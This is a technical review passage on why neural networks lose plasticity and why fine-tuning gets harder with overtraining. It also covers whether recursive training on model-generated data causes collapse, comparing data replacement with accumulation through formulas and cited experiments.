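A network starting its 2,000th task differs only in its weights from the same network starting its first. Researchers have proposed four ways those weights become a worse starting point.

**Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. A unit is inactive if its total input is negative for every example. No gradient then reaches its incoming weights, so gradient descent cannot make it active again unless the inputs from earlier layers change. In the scrambled-digit experiment, up to 25% of units had become inactive after 800 tasks.

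**Growing weights.** Weights tend to get larger during training, and the same step then changes the network less. This is easiest to see in a network with normalisation, a common design feature that rescales signals between layers, so that only the direction of a unit's weights matters and not their overall size. Suppose a unit has two weights:

- With weights (1, 0), a sideways step of 0.1 gives (1, 0.1) and turns their direction by 5.7 degrees.
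- With weights (10, 0), the same step gives (10, 0.1) and turns it by only 0.57 degrees.

When the weights are ten times larger, Adam needs about ten times as many steps to make the same change, because its steps have a roughly fixed size. Plain gradient descent slows down more, because the gradient also becomes ten times smaller. Its step shrinks to 0.01 and turns the direction of the weights by 0.057 degrees. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖θ‖ for Adam and η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, where η is the chosen learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights.

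**Falling rank.** The units in a layer can become so similar that they carry little separate information. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity along the k-th independent direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, even though all four directions are still in use. Training on each task tends to leave the network with a low-rank solution, and training on the next task starts from that solution.

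**Changes in curvature.** Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. If it is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent becomes unstable at step sizes above 2/100 = 0.02. At that limit, the remaining error in the second direction shrinks by only 2% per step. Dohare and colleagues suggest that growing weights make such imbalances worse. Liu and Mou describe another proposal, that prolonged training leaves fewer directions with any curvature, so gradient descent has fewer ways to reduce the loss.

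None of these changes reliably indicates a loss of plasticity by itself. In the scrambled-digit experiment, shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, yet it gave a lower effective rank than ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but had little effect on the number of inactive units, weight size or effective rank.

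Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that a network can have a high-rank internal representation and still be completely unable to learn a new task. In their example with 100 inputs, the representation has an effective rank of 98. The hidden units respond to 98 of the inputs but not to the other two, which are the only ones with a nonzero target. Because the output weights start at zero, the network's output is already correct for the 98 inputs, and the other two produce no gradient because the hidden units don't respond to them. A sufficiently wide network with random weights would remove nearly all of the loss in one step. Whether a network can still learn therefore depends on the new task as well as on its weights. The example is artificial, but it shows that rank is not a reliable general test of plasticity.

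The proposed causes may also be linked. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each weight matrix W is from having perpendicular columns of length 1, using ‖WᵀW − I‖². It proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a small value limits curvature, keeps the units about equally active and prevents the rank from falling far. Its reset moves each matrix to the nearest one with a measure of zero. This reset did better than standard resets on image networks, agents that play games or control simulated robots, and a language model with about 100 million weights.

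### Raising the learning rate again

If large weights make each step too small, larger steps should help. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They propose that grokking and overwriting features from an old task both require updates large enough, relative to the network's weights, to change its internal representations. They kept the weights at their original size by rescaling them during training, then raised the learning rate again when the network had to learn something new.

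Researchers repeated the warm-start experiment by training networks first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then on the whole set for 70 epochs. With both rescaling and a higher learning rate, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of the size of the first dataset. Raising the learning rate without rescaling changed the internal representations less and gave worse results.

This is good evidence that the damage from a warm start is reversible, at least in small image networks. It does not show that the first round saved any work, which was the original reason for warm starts, because every network then trained for the same 70 epochs on the full data. The higher learning rate also has to be temporary, since fine adjustments need small steps. On Atari games, repeatedly raising the learning rate improved some agents but made others unstable. Results were much better when Lyle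 and colleagues stopped raising it after the first 40 million frames and kept it low from then on.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Liu and Mou object that most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another, whereas change in the real world is often gradual. The word "sick", for example, has gained a positive meaning while people still use the old one.

They replaced each sudden switch with a series of small steps. For scrambled images, they gradually blended the old version of each picture into the new one. For random labels, they gradually changed the old label to an even spread over all categories, and then to the new label. For other tasks, they mixed the two datasets and gradually increased the share of the new one. On two image tests and two artificial text tests, gradual change substantially reduced both kinds of plasticity loss. They argue that a small change in the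 task moves the nearest minimum of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. They prove this for a loss that is smooth and bowl-shaped around each minimum, a condition that real networks may not meet.

Some evidence from Dohare and colleagues suggests that making changes gradual does not fully solve the problem. In one of their tests, the error rose even though the inputs changed by only one bit at a time, but that network had only five hidden units. They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. However, a robot's own behaviour affects what it experiences, so its training data can change even when its surroundings don't.

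### Whether scale protects language models

Nearly all of these results come from small networks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight language models on ordinary text. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times with fresh samples of text.

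After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language not in the cycle, and then discarded the copy. They measured the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The models with 5 million and 12 million weights declined from the first cycle onwards, while the one with 83 million improved until the seventh. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. These are small changes, nothing like the collapse on the paired ImageNet tasks, and the researchers had to smooth the measurements to locate the turning points. They then fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

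T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77%, so the delay grows more slowly than model size. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers have already trained models of similar size on more text, such as Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens. But a model with 7 billion weights is more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula fits two of the eight models poorly.

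Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. These models lost plasticity too, so the loss does not require abrupt switches between languages. Abrupt switches may speed it up, as Liu and Mou would predict. The model with 27 million weights had trained on 475 billion tokens of mixed text before it became worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated.

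Weight growth and nearly inactive units, the familiar internal signs of reduced learning ability, explained little of the decline. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while performance declined. In the 12-million-weight model, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle without any increase in nearly inactive units.

### Why more pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

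The best-known evidence from larger language models concerns fine-tuning, a short further round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of training. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on general reasoning questions. Models with 7 billion weights did not show this effect when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

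Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In experiments on much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, they traced it to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

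Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as another case of plasticity loss and point out that their formula fits its timing. The mechanism looks quite different, though. In the small-network experiments, large weights and inactive units make a network respond too little to new data, whereas an overtrained model responds so strongly that new training damages what it has already learned. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic and less stable, which would mean that most of the damage is forgetting.

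Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simple approximation for the size of the damage:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction they move. If the weights of two models move equally far, the model with twice the curvature forgets about twice as much.

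Rofin and colleagues argue that the curvature rises because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, both sensitivity and forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation. The final learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models and still found that those with more pretraining were more sensitive. Longer runs may matter partly because they spend more steps at low rates.

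Experiments that change the training method support the view that the learning rate is important. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate. Before fine-tuning, these models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower, respectively, than the best models trained with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher.

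Watts and colleagues instead reduced curvature directly. At each step, their method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then trains the network to do well despite it. Among models with 60 million weights that learned computer code equally well, those trained with this method forgot 80% less. Using the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

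Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured how well models learned the new task itself, which is closer to the original meaning of plasticity. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights at different strengths of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Weight decay stronger than the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning, even in some cases where it had made the pretrained model worse. For a 1-billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average score on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

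## The view that training on model output degrades each generation

Resetting a network to random weights restores lost plasticity, but it doesn't fix damage from the training data. On this view, each model learns a slightly wrong version of its data, the next learns a slightly wrong version of that model's output, and the errors build up however well each generation learns.

Shumailov and colleagues made the best-known case for this view, in a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2024. They attribute both stages of collapse, the early loss of the tail and the later convergence on something unlike the original, to three sources of error:

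- Statistical approximation error arises because every training set is finite, so some of what a model could produce is missing from the sample that its successor sees. They consider this the main source. It vanishes as the sample grows without limit.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, since a second bell curve can fit the output of the first perfectly.
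- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as gradient descent's preference for some solutions or an unsuitable loss. It would remain even with unlimited data and a network that could represent anything.

A more expressive model can reduce the degradation by following the true distribution more closely, or worsen it by reproducing the noise in its sample more faithfully. The mathematical part of the argument assumes that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

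### How a rare item disappears

Suppose a model learns how often each item occurs by counting, then generates new data by drawing items at those frequencies. There is no training error, so any damage comes from sampling. If an item has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 1,000 is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The next model then gives the item a probability of zero. Under pure replacement, the item can never return, because no later model is trained on an example of it.

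If the item occurs X times in one sample of n, its count in the next sample follows a binomial distribution with n draws and probability X/n. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this process. The chance that the item has disappeared rises from 37% after the first sample to 53% after the second and 84% after the tenth.

Averaged over many such chains, the item's frequency stays at exactly 0.001. In the 16% of chains that still contain it after ten samples, its frequency averages about six times the original. Eventually one item fills the whole sample, and each item's chance of doing so equals its original probability. The rare item therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over, and otherwise it vanishes.

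Losing rare cases can also change which rule a network learns. For example, if the more familiar country is larger in every remaining comparison, nothing in the data will correct a network that uses familiarity to predict size.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their recursion, a word that occurred ten times has about an 18% chance of surviving 100 generations, while one that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. They also ran the process on n-gram models of Wikipedia text, with a million tokens per generation. Their formula for single words predicted the number of surviving words well, even for models that used longer sequences.

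### How a bell curve wanders and narrows

The other standard example is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In each generation, a model estimates the mean μ and variance σ² from n samples, then draws n new samples for its successor. With the usual unbiased estimates, the two quantities change as follows:

μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + σₖ · Z/√n

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ · C/(n − 1)

Here Z is a random number from a standard bell curve, and C is the sum of the squares of n − 1 such numbers, so C/(n − 1) averages 1.

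The mean follows a random walk. Each step has variance σₖ²/n, and the expected value of σₖ² stays at its starting value σ₀². The variances of the steps add up, so after k generations the mean has variance kσ₀²/n. With 100 samples per generation and 100 generations, this equals σ₀², so the mean has typically moved by about one original standard deviation. It has no tendency to return to its starting value, because later models are fitted without any information about that value.

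Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, yet the variance usually shrinks. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.0101 for 100 samples. Over 100 generations the logarithms add up to about −1.01, so a typical chain keeps about 36% of its original variance (e^−1.01 ≈ 0.36). The expected variance is unchanged because about a quarter of chains end with more variance than they started with, and a few with several times as much. After 500 generations, a typical chain keeps less than 1%.

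If the mean of a model's output drifts over generations, the output can be as varied as before but centred on the wrong value. Shrinking variance makes the output repetitive, even if its centre is right. A rare item can disappear while the mean and variance hardly change, so a test of average performance would probably miss the loss.

The two Gaussian failures also correspond to different definitions of model collapse among the eight that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit. But Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, showed that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every chain, because the steps of the random walk shrink along with σ and the mean eventually stops moving. Such a chain is part of a collapse under a definition based on expected distance but not under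 one based on the distance within a single chain, although its variance still goes to zero. Ott also showed that the variance does not vanish if sample sizes grow fast enough for the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … to be finite, where nᵢ is the sample size in generation i.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions as forgetting when the model trains on its own output, so such training causes forgetting by definition. But predictions that drift at random sometimes move back towards those of the original model, and this definition would count that as forgetting too.

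Both examples suggest that sampling error alone causes collapse slowly. For a Gaussian, the typical share of variance left after k generations is about e^(−k/n), where n is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, ten generations would remove only about 0.001% of the variance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could take a very long time if models learn nearly as well as possible from their data. A neural network has far more to estimate than a mean and a variance, so its sampling error is larger. Still, when a network trained on a large dataset gets noticeably worse within a few generations, imperfect training or biased data generation probably causes much of the damage.

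### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models with OPT-125M, the small model that Gu and colleagues also used. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then repeated the following cycle:

1. They divided the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. For each block, the current model wrote the next 64 tokens. Together, these continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original.
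3. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial dataset for five epochs.

They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds and tested every generation on real Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues report that training on generated data raised it by 20 to 28 points, which on the scale of their graphs means from 34 to between the mid-50s and about 60. The later models were therefore much worse than the one trained on real articles but still much better than the pretrained model before fine-tuning, so they had learned part of the task from generated text alone.

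In a second version, each new training set included a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity stayed below about 42. Shumailov and colleagues call this a minor degradation. These models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

Over successive generations, more of the output consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected from the loss of tails. But later generations also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a confused passage on revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

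To test whether repeated phrases caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition during generation. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, because the models avoided repeats by choosing less suitable words.

The experiment is a poor test of the mathematical argument, which assumes that each model draws from its full distribution. The models here used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at every step and outputting the best one at the end, which removes unlikely text by design. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that beam search gets stuck in repetitive loops even when a model has trained only on human text. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing.

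The test was also milder than pure replacement because the prompts came from real articles in every generation and the researchers used real validation text to choose which model to continue from. They note that collapse could be worse without this selection.

### Image generators in three loops

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem in image generators. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, named by analogy with mad cow disease. The main experiments used StyleGAN2 for faces and a diffusion model for handwritten digits. Every generation started from random weights.

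They compared three loops, which differ in the real data available to each generation:

| Loop | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Quality and variety fall within five generations |
| Synthetic augmentation | The original real images, plus images from earlier models | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real images each time, plus images from earlier models | With enough real images, no continuing decline |

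These results are for generators that sample without favouring their most typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and variety by how much of the range of real images the model covered. In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces became stronger with each generation. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible and their ten groups had merged into one.

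The cross-hatching may come from the design of StyleGAN2. If so, it is a systematic error, unlike the random walk, because every generation pushes the images in the same direction. Systematic errors add up much faster than random ones, which partly cancel, and a larger sample would not remove them.

For the faces, the synthetic augmentation loop kept the full real dataset and added images from all previous generations. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Their evidence is too weak to show this, because results that worsen for a few generations may later level off. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) credits Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, with showing that accumulating data can limit the damage.

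In the fresh data loop, the diffusion model trained on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones in each generation. It eventually settled at the same distance from the real data whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real digits. In simulations with Gaussians, a moderate amount of synthetic data even improved the result, because it carried information from real samples that earlier models had trained on. When sampling favoured typical outputs, too much synthetic data made the result worse than training on the new real samples alone.

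### How the choice of sampling speeds up the loss

Developers rarely let a model draw from its full distribution, because unlikely outputs are often poor ones. A common adjustment is temperature, T. If the model gives output i a probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature makes likely outputs more likely. At a temperature of 0.9, an output that was 1,000 times less likely than the most common one becomes 1,000^(1/0.9) ≈ 2,150 times less likely. Even if the next model learns these new probabilities perfectly from unlimited samples, sampling from it at 0.9 applies the exponent again. After ten rounds, the combined exponent is (1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 2.87, and the output is about 400 million times less likely than the most common one.

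Temperature never reduces a probability to exactly zero, but some other methods do. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90% or 95%.

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six sampling methods by training two language models recursively on synthetic text alone. Beam search and always choosing the most likely token caused the fastest collapse, although the decline then slowed. Among the methods that choose tokens at random, a temperature of 0.9 produced the most repetitive text, even though it is a mild setting. At that temperature, the diversity of both models' output fell by 70% between the first generation and the tenth.

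With images, Alemohammad and colleagues used a parameter λ, which is 1 for unbiased sampling and smaller when the model favours typical outputs. For a Gaussian, each model draws its samples with variance λσ² instead of σ². At λ = 0.7, the expected variance after ten generations is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3% of the original. But the random walk of the mean nearly stops, because its steps shrink so quickly. With 100 samples per generation, the total variance of all its steps, however long the chain continues, is

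(σ₀²/100) · (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) ≈ 0.023σ₀²

Sampling closer to the centre makes the variance shrink faster, so the mean typically moves by only about 0.15 of the original standard deviation in total.

The image generators behaved similarly. With biased sampling, the quality of individual faces and digits no longer fell, but variety disappeared faster than before. The diffusion model kept producing legible digits, but they converged towards a single version of each one, so someone judging the images one at a time would not have noticed the loss of variety.

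Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved that keeping old data doesn't by itself prevent this kind of loss. In their model, each new output joins a growing dataset from which nothing is ever removed, and the next model learns the frequencies in that dataset almost exactly. The long-run result depends on temperature:

- Below 1, a few outputs come to dominate. In the limit of perfect learning, it is almost always just one.
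- Above 1, the model produces some outputs about equally often and the rest almost never.
- At exactly 1, the frequencies drift by a finite amount, provided that the training errors average out. A larger original dataset makes the drift smaller.

The loss occurs because the original data become an ever smaller share of the total. It is much slower than when new data replace the old, because the original examples of a rare output remain in the dataset. That output's share can halve only if the dataset at least doubles in size. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, and enough outside data at each step prevents the loss.

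### How losing the tail changes scaling laws

In many tasks, a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Tale of Tails* that synthetic data can break such laws before models visibly deteriorate, so that adding more data no longer reduces error.

Their simplest example is a model that memorises answers. Each question has one correct answer, and the i-th most common question occurs with a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The model answers every question it has seen and no others. A sample of T questions covers roughly the T^(1/β) most common ones, and the error is the total probability of the rest:

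error ≈ T^−(1−1/β)

With β = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so eight times as much data halves the error. Now suppose that the training data come from a model that never produces questions beyond rank k. The error becomes

error ≈ T^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1)

More synthetic data cannot reduce the second term. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, questions beyond the cutoff make up about 2.4% of real questions, and the error stops falling after roughly k^β ≈ 32,000 samples. Top-p sampling can cause the cutoff, but so can limited training data, because a generator trained on T₀ real examples has seen only about the T₀^(1/β) most common questions.

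Under pure resampling, the loss grows more slowly than the number of generations, because questions that survive the first sample often have several copies in it and are therefore harder to lose in the next. With β = 1.5, the recursion of Suresh and colleagues gives a loss after ten generations of about 1.8 times the loss after one. Dohmatob and colleagues estimate that each further generation adds an error term of the same size, which would make the loss after ten generations ten times the loss after one. That estimate is too high for pure resampling.

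Low temperature makes the tail thinner without cutting it off, so the error continues to fall as data grows, but more slowly. If β = 1.5, one round at a temperature of 0.9 changes the exponent in the scaling law from −0.33 to −0.30. After ten rounds the exponent is about −0.12, and halving the error takes nearly 400 times as much data instead of eight times as much.

Two experiments with real networks support the general prediction. In one, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which networks learn new divisors in sudden bursts. A network trained only on this transformer's output stopped improving earlier than one trained on correct data, and it never learned some of the divisors that the other network did. The lost tail included whole skills as well as rare facts.

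The other experiment used Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. In each generation, the model was given the first 96 tokens of a real passage and generated the next 32, and the next model trained only on those 32. The first generation of synthetic text was still useful but gave smaller gains as its quantity grew, and the second was much less useful. All generations used top-p sampling at 90% and a temperature of 0.9, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these settings and recursive training.

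When 2% of each training set was original text, the decline was much smaller. The theory predicts that if a share π of the data is real, the error plateaus, then starts to fall again after about k^β/π samples. In the example with a cutoff at 1,000 questions, 2% of real data would end the plateau at about 1.6 million samples, fifty times as many as when it began. This recovery is complete only for tasks in which every question has one correct answer. Ordinary text allows many continuations, and a model trained on the mixture learns the mixture's probabilities, which differ from those of real text no matter how much data it has.

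## The view that keeping the real data prevents collapse

The case for collapse rests largely on experiments that discard most or all of the original data at each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply that new web pages appear beside old ones instead of replacing them, and that developers train on growing collections. Meta, for example, trained three successive versions of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Human writing stays in such a collection, though it may become a smaller share of it.

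Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, makes the same objection to the *Nature* paper, whose language-model experiments discarded either all or 90% of the original data and never let the training set grow. Schaeffer considers both choices unrealistic. If this view is right, most of the damage comes from throwing data away, and training on model output does little harm as long as the original data remain in the training set.

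### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their claim for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. Real examples follow y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples. It then produces new values of y for the same inputs by adding fresh noise to its predictions, and the next model learns from those values.

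Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already worked out the error under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted their calculation to accumulation:

replacement: Eₙ = E₁ · n

accumulation: Eₙ = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here Eₙ is the error of the n-th model beyond the unavoidable noise in y, and E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 10 inputs, 111 examples and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. By the tenth generation, replacement multiplies it by 10, to 1.0, while accumulation multiplies it by about 1.55, to 0.155. After that, the error keeps growing at the same rate under replacement, but under accumulation it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times the first model's error.

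The squares come from the shrinking weight of each new batch. In generation i, the training set consists of i equal batches. The newest batch comes from the previous model and matches it on average, so only the batch's fresh noise moves the estimate. Because the batch makes up 1/i of the data, its noise moves the estimate 1/i as far as it would if the model trained on that batch alone. The error depends on the square of this distance, so generation i contributes 1/i². Noise from different generations is independent, so the contributions add up. If each new batch instead replaces the earlier data, it makes up the whole training set, and every generation contributes 1.

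Accumulation also gives later models more data, which would help even if all of it were synthetic. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a scheme in which generation i trains on i·T examples, all from the latest model. The larger sample averages out more of the noise, so generation i adds 1/i to the factor. By the tenth generation the factor is 2.93, so most of the improvement from 10 to 1.55 comes from the size of the training set. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so in this comparison only keeping the old data stops the error from growing indefinitely.

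### How far the result extends

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same factor for a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. With enough data, these models' estimation errors behave like those of linear regression.

The result also holds for the bell curves that Shumailov and colleagues used to demonstrate collapse. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that with n samples per generation and accumulation, the expected variance approaches

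σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples, keeping the real data preserves 98.4% of the original variance, and the fitted mean is typically off by about 0.13 of the original standard deviation, however many generations follow. If each generation's data replaces the last, a typical chain keeps only 36% of its variance after 100 generations. The size of the synthetic batches matters little. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that even if batch size varies between generations, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the first model. If every batch also contains a fixed share of new real data, the error goes to zero.

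Dey and Donoho's proof fixes the number of generations and lets the batches grow, so it doesn't cover a very long chain with batches of limited size. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, addressed this case for models whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters. They showed that for the error to stay small, the batch size needs to grow only very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

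They proved that without smoothness, keeping the real data may not help. In their counterexample, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a movable spike that becomes extremely narrow as its share of the probability grows. After training on n real numbers, the first model is almost exactly right and places a probability of only about 1/(4n) between 2 and 3. When it generates n numbers, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one lands there. If one does, the second model collapses even though half of its training data are real. It fits the data best by putting a very narrow spike on that number, which takes a substantial share of probability away from the true range.

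The example is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that collapse this fast can happen without such abrupt behaviour. They expect most neural networks to satisfy their smoothness conditions at least approximately.

Kazdan and colleagues describe a more ordinary exception, in which every generation makes the same kind of error. Kernel density estimation generates a new example by picking a training example at random and adding noise with variance h². Under replacement, each generation adds h² to the variance. Under accumulation, generation i adds only h²/i, because many of the examples it copies from are old ones. After 1,000 generations, the added variance is about 7.5h² instead of 1,000h², but it keeps growing. Reducing h as the dataset grows solves the problem. Accumulation is therefore less effective against systematic errors than against random ones, whose contributions shrink as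 1/i².

### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues turned to linear regression to explain what they had first seen in experiments with real networks. In their experiment on children's stories, the original dataset contained 470 million tokens, and each language model made a single pass through its training data. The table gives the loss on held-out stories from the original data:

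| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

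Losses of 1.82, 2.91 and 9.85 correspond to perplexities of about 6, 18 and 19,000. Low-temperature sampling therefore severely degraded models under replacement but hardly affected them under accumulation. As in linear regression, more synthetic data reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When the smallest model trained on an all-synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, its fourth-generation loss was 2.18.

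The researchers trained a diffusion model to generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting from 40,000 real examples. Over eight generations, its loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, the loss rose sharply in the first generation trained on synthetic data but changed little afterwards, which does not look like the steady growth in linear regression.

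The third test trained variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images into a short code and rebuild them, on photographs of celebrities' faces. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the generated faces eventually converged on a single type. Adding the output to the earlier data slowed the decline considerably, but the error still rose from one generation to the next.

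Larger language models gave similar results in fine-tuning. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on a dataset of about 12,500 examples of following instructions. Performance on real examples collapsed when model output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether slowly worsening faces count as collapse depends on the definition. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in 28 papers fall into three families:

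| What changes | Definitions of model collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | It rises catastrophically; it rises at all; it rises without limit |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero; whole categories disappear or merge; rare cases disappear; the model produces things unlike any real data |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes |

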